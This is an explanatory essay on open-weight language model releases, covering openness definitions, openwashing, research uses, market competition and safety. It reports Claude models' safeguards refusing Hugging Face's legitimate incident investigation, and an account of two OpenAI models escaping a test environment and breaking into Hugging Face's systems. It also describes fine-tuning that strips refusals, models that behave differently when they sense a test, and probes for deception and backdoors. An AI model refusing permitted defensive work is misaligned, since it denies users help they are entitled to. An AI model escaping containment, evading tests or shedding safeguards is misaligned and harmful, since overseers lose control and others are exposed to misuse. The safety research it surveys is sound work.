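# Open language model releases: the case for praise, the case for criticism, and what openness does to safety claims

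## What does it mean to call a language model open?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let people use their strongest models only through the developer's own service. Others put the model itself online, where anyone can download, run and alter it. These include DeepSeek in China, Mistral AI in France and Amazon in the United States, which released its Ergo model this way in December 2026. Supporters credit such releases with advancing research and competition, while critics object that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is released. Both sides use the word "open", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

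### What weights are

These developers publish the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model first turns each fragment of text (a token) into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies those numbers by weights and adds the results, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. In training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in an existing text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights contain the model's knowledge, its skills, and its habits, such as declining to help with a crime.

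The result is an ordinary but very large file. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article in the German trade press. Running it requires at least four or eight current data-centre graphics cards, depending on the type, so although anyone may download Ergo, few people own a machine that can run it.

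Someone who has the file and the hardware to run it can do things that the user of a closed model (one that people can reach only through a service its developer controls) cannot. For example, a hospital can run the model in its own building, so that patients' records never travel to the developer. KIberblick points out that Amazon's cloud does not currently offer to process requests to Ergo within the European Union alone. A European firm that needs that guarantee must therefore host the weights itself or find another host that offers it.

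The file also stays the same for as long as its holder keeps it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, note that many research teams built their work on OpenAI's davinci models, which OpenAI later retired, putting the reproducibility of much published science in doubt. Someone who holds the weights can also inspect the numbers inside the model while it runs, instead of seeing only its answers. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Some closed services sell fine-tuning too, but the developer runs the training on its own system and decides what to allow. Anyone who has the file can also pass it on, altered or not. Ergo's licence even permits resale, as long as a copy of the licence is included.

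### From closed service to full open source

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, distinguishes seven levels of access to a model. Four count as closed, and in these the weights stay with the developer. The developer may keep the model entirely to itself, offer it inside an app, offer it through an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests), or let API customers fine-tune it. At the other three levels the weights are public, and the levels differ in what comes with them.

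| Form of release | Weights | Code | Training data | Documentation | Licence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | No | No | As much as the developer chooses | Terms of service | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Yes | Usually only what is needed to run the model | Rarely | From a brief summary to a long technical report | From very permissive to custom terms with bans | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) |
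| Weights, code and data with use restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extensive | Bans certain uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Full open source | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a full account of it | Extensive | No limits on use | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Most of the models that newspapers call open belong in the second row, which covers a wide range of licence terms. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Under it, a company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate contract once its total revenue, including that of affiliated firms, reaches $20 million in twelve months. The licence also prohibits a list of uses for everyone.

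It is doubtful how much such terms restrain anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. It concludes that the technical availability of weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the legal restrictions attached to them. That seems right for misuse, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. But the licence matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a product on a model.

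### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The term "open source" comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has maintained its definition for more than two decades. In October 2024 the Initiative published a version for AI. Under this definition, the Open Source Initiative counts an AI system as open source if its terms give everyone four freedoms:

- to use the system for any purpose, without asking permission;
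- to study how it works and inspect its components;
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- to share it, with or without modifications.

People need the right materials to modify a system, so the definition also requires developers to supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and say where to get the data that is public or for sale.

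The definition thus does not require the data itself. The Initiative explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that legal and ethical problems prevent some data from being distributed freely (medical records, for example). Some people in the open source community thought this was too lenient, and one discussion on the Initiative's forum is titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*.

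Even so, few well-known models qualify. Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite all fall short, according to a January 2025 presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open source within organisations. R1 has a permissive licence but does not qualify because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Amazon's Ergo does not qualify because its licence forbids users to attack other people's computer systems with it, and a licence with that restriction does not grant use "for any purpose". A model whose licence bans misuse is therefore not open source, even if the ban is sensible.

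The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from the British industry body OpenUK, says that the meaning of open source in AI is unresolved and that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support". It also says that people have moved from the term "open source" to "open weight". Amazon's announcement of Ergo uses the newer term.

### Openwashing

To openwash is to take credit for openness while withholding most of what an open release should include. The charge predates the current generation of models, and the study that did the most to document it is by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open, and judged each on 14 points, such as whether the developer had released the training data, the source code, the weights, a peer-reviewed paper and a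 proper licence. On each point, a system scored 1 if it was open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed.

They illustrate the method with two models that their makers called open. For BloomZ, the BigScience project published the code for training and running the model and documented its data in detail. For Llama 2, Meta released only the scripts for running it, required a consent form for access to the weights, and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Roughly the bottom third of the text generators in the survey came with little more than their weights. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, while those from small and non-commercial teams ranked highest.

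Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also suggested that companies might call their models open to avoid documentation work as well as to improve their image. The draft of the European Union's AI Act that they read in early 2024 exempted models under free and open licences from some documentation requirements.

Their scoring oddly counts all 14 points equally, so a convenient software package earns as much as the training data. They grant that other weightings would suit other purposes, but they resist a single yes-or-no test because it would give company lobbyists a single target. The survey and the Initiative's definition can disagree about the same model. BloomZ scored near the top of the survey, yet its licence restricts harmful uses of the weights, a restriction that the Initiative's first freedom rules out.

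The survey has since grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which ranked OLMo first in July 2025. Its editors have kept making the charge. They judged that Lumo, an assistant the privacy company Proton called open source, was not open in any respect. When Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 but not the training data, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, made the same objection to people who called Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, open source.

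Developers have defensible reasons for withholding some things. Özcan and colleagues mention privacy and protecting a competitive advantage, and ask only that companies say precisely what they are sharing. On that view, the problem is inaccurate labeling, and a company that withholds its data but calls its model "open-weight" has misled nobody.

### Openness, transparency and safety practice

Openness in this sense concerns what a user receives. Transparency is how much a company discloses about its data, methods and tests, and about how people use its models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on this disclosure. A company can publish weights and say almost nothing about where they came from, or withhold its weights and publish long reports on its tests. Safety practice is what a developer does about risk, including testing for dangerous abilities and deciding who inside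 the company may stop a release.

In 2025, Meta was more open with its model weights than with its safety assessments. It published the weights of Llama 4, its most advanced series at the time, and it had a written framework for judging the risks of its models. But Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Llama 4 against that framework, and Meta had not promised in the framework to publish one. Meta may well have run the tests, but outsiders could not learn whether it had followed its framework, even though they could run the model on their own machines.

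### Which safeguards survive a download

Safeguards are the measures that developers take against misuse. Some are part of the model. A developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, or filter the training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous facts. Others belong to the service that runs the model, which can screen requests and answers, log what customers do, limit how fast they can send requests, and close the accounts of those who abuse it.

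Users of an app cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter in the app. Jasser asked Kimi K3 about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and got a refusal. This was political censorship rather than protection against misuse, but it too could have come from either source. Only a refusal that comes from the weights would carry over to a downloaded copy of the model.

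Once people download the weights, the service's protections no longer apply. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that safety training is then the only mitigation left, although they also count the filtering of training data among the most durable defences. Their view has some credibility because the framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. A developer can ship a filter program with the model to help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone with the weights can leave it switched off.

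Safeguards trained into a model can also be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which a little fine-tuning undid a model's refusals. Researchers have done this to a closed model too, through its fine-tuning service, but it costs far less with public weights, and the developer can't stop it by closing the user's account. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 under a licence that forbids users to deliberately bypass its safeguards. The next day, KIberblick reported that versions without the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

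### No recall

A developer cannot undo a release of weights. Hugging Face or another host can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but people who have saved the weights privately can post them again. Flaws are also harder to fix. The operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. As Tse and colleagues observe, a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it cannot reverse that decision. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

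One response is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and to more as it checks the risks. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then the company widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find problems before the weights are published, while it can still act on them.

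### From GPT-2 to Ergo

- **2019.** OpenAI announced GPT-2, at first held back the full model for fear of misuse, and published it in stages over the year. It kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor, to itself.
- **2023.** Meta released Llama and then Llama 2, and Mistral AI published its first models. Open weights became a serious alternative to closed services.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's closed o1 model on a number of benchmarks.
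- **August 2025.** OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. At 2.8 trillion parameters it was the largest open-weight model up to then.
- **December 2026.** Amazon released Ergo.

The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, now publish many of the strongest open weights. In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) compares the model with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.AI's GLM 5.3, as well as Mistral Large 4 from France and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from the United States. The best closed models are still ahead on most of Amazon's tests. On the company's internal software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks, compared with 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Firms change their release terms, partly for commercial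 reasons. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its language models after GPT-2 and resumed with gpt-oss, but it keeps GPT-6 Astra closed.

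## What do open releases contribute to research?

Researchers use open-weight models heavily, even though the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model as a tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, 87% of the papers that used several families of models included at least one open-weight family. Among papers that used a single family, 44% used an open-weight one, and about the same share used OpenAI's GPT models.

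Some of these researchers chose open models for reasons other than openness. Much of the recent growth came from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin concludes that science has not generally shifted toward openness, and many of these teams might have been equally willing to use Qwen through a closed service.

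CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 250 papers that depended on access to a model's weights with more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, including continuing a model's general training, compressing it and combining it with other models. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly needed them too. Prompting, which means sending a model inputs and recording its outputs, did not. Almost all the work in the closed-model papers was prompting. CSET chose the first group of papers because they needed weights, so its figures show the range of such research but not how common it is.

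### Experiments that need the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each token. They can look for patterns that accompany false answers, for example, and change the activations while the model runs to see whether its answers change. A closed service returns only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few tokens. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model whose provider supplies its internal states.

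Some simple tests of a language model require the probabilities it gives to possible words, not just the text it produces. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model distinguishes what is physically possible from what is not, a researcher can compare the probability it gives to "leaves", which is odd but would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which would not. A user of a closed service sees only the word the model produced, which may be neither.

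In a controlled fine-tuning experiment, a researcher trains two copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect, then compares the results. This requires a fixed starting model and control over the training method. Closed fine-tuning services offer little of either, and CSET found that they do not allow customised training.

Researchers also use fine-tuning to test whether someone can remove a model's safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that testers need the weights because an attacker will have them. He reports that safeguards added late in training usually fail within a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run such tests to check its claims about these safeguards.

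Repeating a result requires a model that stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the test on them. A closed service also contains more than a model. It may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a good arithmetic score might be due to the calculator. Someone with the weights can run the model by itself, but they still need to record their hardware and software, which can also affect the results.

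Closed models are still useful to science. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, others can check the proof even after the model has changed. Social scientists who study the effects of chatbots should generally study the ones people use. And when a model is only a tool, its ability may matter more than its openness. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) praises open-weight models for their low cost and for keeping data in-house, but finds them less useful in practice for theoretical physics. It warns that physicists would be at a disadvantage if their institutions required them to use only open-weight models.

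### Three safety studies

Safety tests rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal difference between the two situations in six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer they subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences over the pairs. Scaled to length 1, the average gives a direction, v. The score of any new prompt x is then

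s(x) = a(x) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations at the prompt's last token. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles the one for a real user, and a low score that it resembles the one for an evaluator. Researchers call this kind of measure a linear probe.

The researchers tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from a test of honesty. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen conversation outscored a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when another AI model read 3,000 responses from each of the six models, it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. A prompt's probe score also barely predicted whether the response would mention a test. When the researchers pushed the activations of three of the models toward the evaluator side, however, those models mentioned tests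 more often.

The probe may have partly responded to differences in style between real conversations and test questions. Still, a tester using a closed service, which provides only answers, would have missed the internal difference.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tests whether this internal difference affects safety scores. The researchers computed a similar direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and added it to the activations at three layers. The model became worse at telling tests from ordinary use, and the share of 200 harmful requests it complied with rose by 7.5 percentage points. Random changes of matching size had no such effect. The increase amounts to about 15 requests on one small model, which is too little to show that safety scores in general are inflated, but the experiment suggests a way to check.

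Methods like these do not automatically transfer from one behaviour to another. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two ways of computing a direction, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method was better at detecting deception and the other at producing it, but the pattern was reversed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

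To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that gives false answers even though its weights contain the true ones. Many teams have trained models to lie for this purpose. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the open-weight examples and concludes that none comes with good enough evidence that the model believes its answers are false, since it may only have learned to produce certain outputs for certain inputs.

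*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the religious movement Falun Gong, but sometimes answer correctly, so the facts must be somewhere in the weights. The team asked two of these models 90 such questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. Fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China made the answers more truthful. Linear probes detected many of the falsehoods, as did the simpler method of asking the censored model to judge its own answers. No technique removed every false answer.

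Users of a closed service could have tried the last method, but the probes required access to the model's activations. The findings may not apply more broadly, because censorship of known topics may not resemble a model concealing its own mistakes. The team also limited its main experiments to models that fit on a single graphics card. Kimi K3 has more than fifty times as many parameters as the largest model in the study by Heidari and colleagues, and few university laboratories could run it, let alone examine it this way.

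### What fully open models add

A researcher who has only the weights can rarely tell what caused a model's behaviour. Missing information about the training data can undermine even experiments that seem not to need it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) discusses attempts to improve open-weight models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for each correct answer. In some of these experiments, rewards unrelated to correctness worked as well as real ones. One explanation, which outsiders could not confirm or rule out without the data, is that the developer's earlier training data already contained the test questions, so almost any further training would raise the score.

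The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, makes the OLMo models partly for this reason. With Olmo 3 it published the weights, about six trillion tokens of training text, the code, the training logs and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For its own reinforcement-learning experiments, the team removed material that overlapped with the earlier training data. This makes memorised test questions a much less likely explanation if a score improves.

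Checkpoints let researchers see when a behaviour appeared. Heidari and colleagues ran their probe on Olmo 3 at four stages. The internal difference between tests and ordinary use was already present in the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. It became clearer after training on example answers and changed little after that. In the larger model, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% at the first stage to 6.1% at the last. On this evidence, a developer who wanted to prevent the behaviour would also need to look at earlier stages of training.

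Other researchers use OLMo because they know what is in its data. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method for detecting whether a model has trained on a test's questions. Checking the method required models for which the answer was already known, and two OLMo models had trained on a known set of mathematics problems. The method detected this training with high confidence on all four of its measures for the newer model, but on only two for the older one. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) uses Olmo 3's checkpoints to trace how reasoning models came to write "wait" before they reconsider an answer. However, Ai2 did not document the exact training step of one final model.

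In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that people who download a model still cannot see how its developer built it or what it learned from. He calls such a release "open distribution". Outsiders cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or properly audit how fairly it represents different groups. He wants developers to also release the code, the tools, and either the data or a thorough account of it that others can audit. Landay also argues that most of the major advances in AI, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, came from published research that other people could take apart and build on. If the leading work is no longer published, he says, the next generation of researchers will depend on whatever a few companies choose to disclose.

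Landay is right about the data, but he goes too far when he says that without it researchers can only observe a finished system from the outside. In the studies of Qwen and Llama, researchers examined the models' internals. His historical argument mainly supports publishing methods, since other laboratories could adopt the transformer from a paper. A company can publish its methods while withholding its weights and data, or release its weights and explain very little about its methods.

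He would like universities to build leading models themselves, but the obvious obstacle is money. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics cards. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, not counting research on ideas that might have extended the schedule. Kimi K3 is almost ninety times as large. The chair of Ai2's board said it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. By May 2026, at least ten of the institute's former staff had gone to Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team.

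Ai2 has continued with smaller models. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints. Training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics cards. These models are suitable for studying how models learn, but not for studying behaviour that appears only in much larger models.

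### Do many eyes make models safer?

Programmers have a saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", known as Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Supporters of open weights apply the same idea to AI, as in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from technology companies. The argument has three premises: outsiders can find a flaw, someone can fix it, and users will adopt the fix.

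Open Source Security's post *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) argues that the law in its title never really held, even for software. It says open-source code was often good because its developers worried that someone might look. That worry could also make AI developers more careful, but only with the parts they publish. A company that withholds its training data would not face the same pressure to choose that data carefully.

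Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its billions of weights, as a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that no tools reliably detect whether a model has been tampered with or contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger). Semgrep sells security software and has an interest in such warnings, but the studies above support the same conclusion. Researchers design a probe to find a particular pattern, and a backdoor may give them no hint of which pattern to look for. Outsiders can still find many faults by testing a model's behaviour, and with the weights they can test as much as they like, without filters or the developer's permission, though they may not find faults that somebody has deliberately hidden.

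Fixing a model usually means training it further, which adjusts many weights at once and may affect unrelated behaviour, whereas a software patch changes only a few lines. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. It is also hard to confirm that a flaw has gone. Casademunt and colleagues made Qwen more truthful without making it reliable. If the fault came from the training data, the cleanest remedy may be to remove the bad data and train again, which outsiders can attempt only with a fully open model and a good deal of money. The software around a model is easier to fix. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) promotes NOOA, a framework for testing and tracing AI agents. NOOA is ordinary code, so the old argument applies to it about as well as to other software.

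Software users are often slow to install updates, but they usually have a reason to, because a security hole exposes them to attack. Users of models sometimes have a similar reason. For example, a bank whose open-weight model leaks customers' data will want the corrected version if it hears about it. Tse and colleagues worry that many applications share a few base models, so one flaw can appear in many products, whose makers must each decide whether to update. Old versions also stay in use for years. Researchers were still experimenting on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2026, more than two years after its release, and its stability is an advantage for them.

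Someone who uses a flawed model to get help with a crime has an incentive to keep the flaw, and the victims have no say in whether that copy is updated. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered specifically to remove the safeguards. Outside scrutiny of this sort of flaw can improve the next model and warn the people who might be harmed, but it does little about the copies already in circulation.

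### Deep access to closed models

A developer could allow scrutiny without publishing a model by giving vetted researchers access to it. Some of the changes this requires would be modest. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact version of a model, keep that version available for a reasonable time, run it without hidden additions, and report the probability of any word a researcher asks about. OpenAI's original GPT-3 service did some of this, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that guarantees stable versions today.

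A more ambitious scheme would let researchers read and alter activations on the company's own machines. The engineering is realistic, since the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States already gives researchers free remote access to the internals of widely used open-weight models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for secure access for independent third parties, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading closed model was misaligned because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. With access to the activations, the evaluator might have tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeated the tests.

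For some purposes, such access would be better than an open release. It could cover the most capable models, including ones not yet on sale, without giving attackers anything to download. A developer could also show vetted researchers the training data and checkpoints, which most open-weight companies withhold. The researchers could run probes, try to remove safeguards and trace a behaviour back to its source. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, compares the idea to restricted medical databases but says it would need careful new design.

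When researchers use a model on a company's servers, the company decides who gets access, and it may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Even if an independent body chose them instead, a scientist who doubted a published result could not download the model and repeat the experiment, and the developer could retire the model before anyone had checked the result. Researchers also could not compress the model, combine it with others or adapt it to a neglected language. Governments can interrupt access as well. Stanford HAI reports that an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline in 2026. Such an order would halt any experiment on the company's servers, while a laboratory that had already downloaded an open-weight model could continue its work.

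## Do open releases increase competition and spread power?

Not having to rely on a developer's servers matters to paying customers as well as to scientists. A company that wants to use a closed model must buy access from the developer or one of its partners, at a price the developer sets. If the model is open-weight, the company can buy access from any firm with the hardware to run it, or run it in-house.

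### How free weights lower prices

Training a large model is a huge one-off expense. After that, each answer costs only the computing needed to produce it. A closed developer tries to recover both costs, and can charge even more if customers have no good alternative. A firm that hosts somebody else's open weights paid nothing for the training, so it can profit at a price slightly above the cost of computing. If it charges much more, another host can offer the same model for less.

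*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined competition on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models and pay by the token. Sixteen hosts offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed model GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

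The closed models may have cost more partly because they were better. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models with similar test scores and still found the open ones about 90% cheaper.

Some hosts compress the weights to save money, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the same model varied between hosts in speed, reliability and answer quality. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but buyers could not tell from the price whether the answers would be good.

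Running the weights in-house is often a poor way to save money. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a machine that receives one request per second can cost 17.5 times as much per token as the same machine at full load. A small clinic would mostly be paying for idle chips. It may still want its own machine for privacy, but a commercial host would probably be cheaper, because its many customers can keep its machines busy.

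Open weights are only one reason prices have fallen. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model that is at least as good. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the decline sped up in May 2024 and credits both a price war that DeepSeek started and OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o mini, another cheap closed model.

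### Who uses open models, and for what

Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) has the newest figures. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that these models also handled most of the traffic on a similar service run by Vercel, a cloud company.

| Period | Service | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
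|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | – | OpenRouter |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | – | Kitson |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | Just over a quarter | OpenRouter |

These services are a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter handled about 1% of it in 2025, and its customers chose a service designed for switching between models. The figures also leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines.

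Token counts favour models that do long, repetitive jobs. By November 2026, 79% of OpenRouter's tokens came from agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November, but rereading may explain some of the fall, since text the model has recently processed costs about an eighth as much as new text. The fall in the average does not mean that any particular model became 84% cheaper.

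Closed models still earn most of the money. Customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open models, according to the November figures. Many developers seem to use open models for bulk work and pay extra for a closed model when a mistake would be expensive.

Open models are also harder to deploy. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers said they used open models, but only 51% of the organisations that adopted them got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it had no reason to exaggerate this problem. It blames a lack of tools and support, which closed suppliers usually sell with the model.

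### Can customers leave?

In 2025 many customers stayed with closed models even when an open one scored higher on tests and cost less. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion that year by switching, but they stress that the estimate considers only price and test scores. A company may have spent months building software around one model, and in an interview with Eastwood for *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle acknowledged that switching would be expensive at first. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were trying several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one.

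Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models vanished and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1% to 3.5%, because some closed models were cheap too. This is the best evidence against claims that open models greatly increase competition, but the estimate assumes that closed developers would not raise their prices once their open rivals were gone, and it dates from a time when open models handled about a fifth of the tokens.

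Customers who already use open models do switch between developers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter each month. Meta's share of those models' tokens was 37% in January 2025, but by August it had no models in the top ten. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had a 27% share a month later.

Open weights also protect customers from a supplier that raises its prices. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Its customers could look for another host, or rent hardware and run the published weights themselves. Customers of a closed developer would have had to pay the new price or change models.

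### The argument from concentrated power

If a few companies control the best AI, everyone who relies on it is exposed to those companies' failures and decisions. In June 2026, an American export-control order took two of Anthropic's models offline for about 20 days. Customers lost access through no fault of their own and had no way to restore it.

A supplier can also refuse particular kinds of work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis as if it were an attack. Hugging Face made progress after switching to a version of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2. The same refusals might have stopped a real attacker, so the incident supports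 having an alternative more than it counts against safeguards.

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, also warns that a handful of dominant companies could persuade governments to write rules that keep competitors out. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, warning about the cultural influence of proprietary systems "that will soon mediate everyone's digital diet". If people get most of their information through AI assistants, whoever controls the assistants can influence what they read and believe.

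In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and her colleagues distinguish four things that people might want to spread more widely: the use of AI, the ability to develop it, the profits from it, and decisions about how to govern it. Publishing weights helps directly with use and development. It doesn't give the public a say in governance, and may even take a decision away from them, because a company that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on everyone without asking. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and another group of co-authors argue that the risks of releasing some future models may outweigh the benefits, and that developers should look for other ways to share influence.

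Supporters often shift between these meanings. The customers who lost access to Claude in June needed a model they could keep using, which open weights provide. But someone who objects to a few executives deciding how AI will change society needs laws or public institutions, which open weights don't provide.

### Chips, data centres and the route to customers

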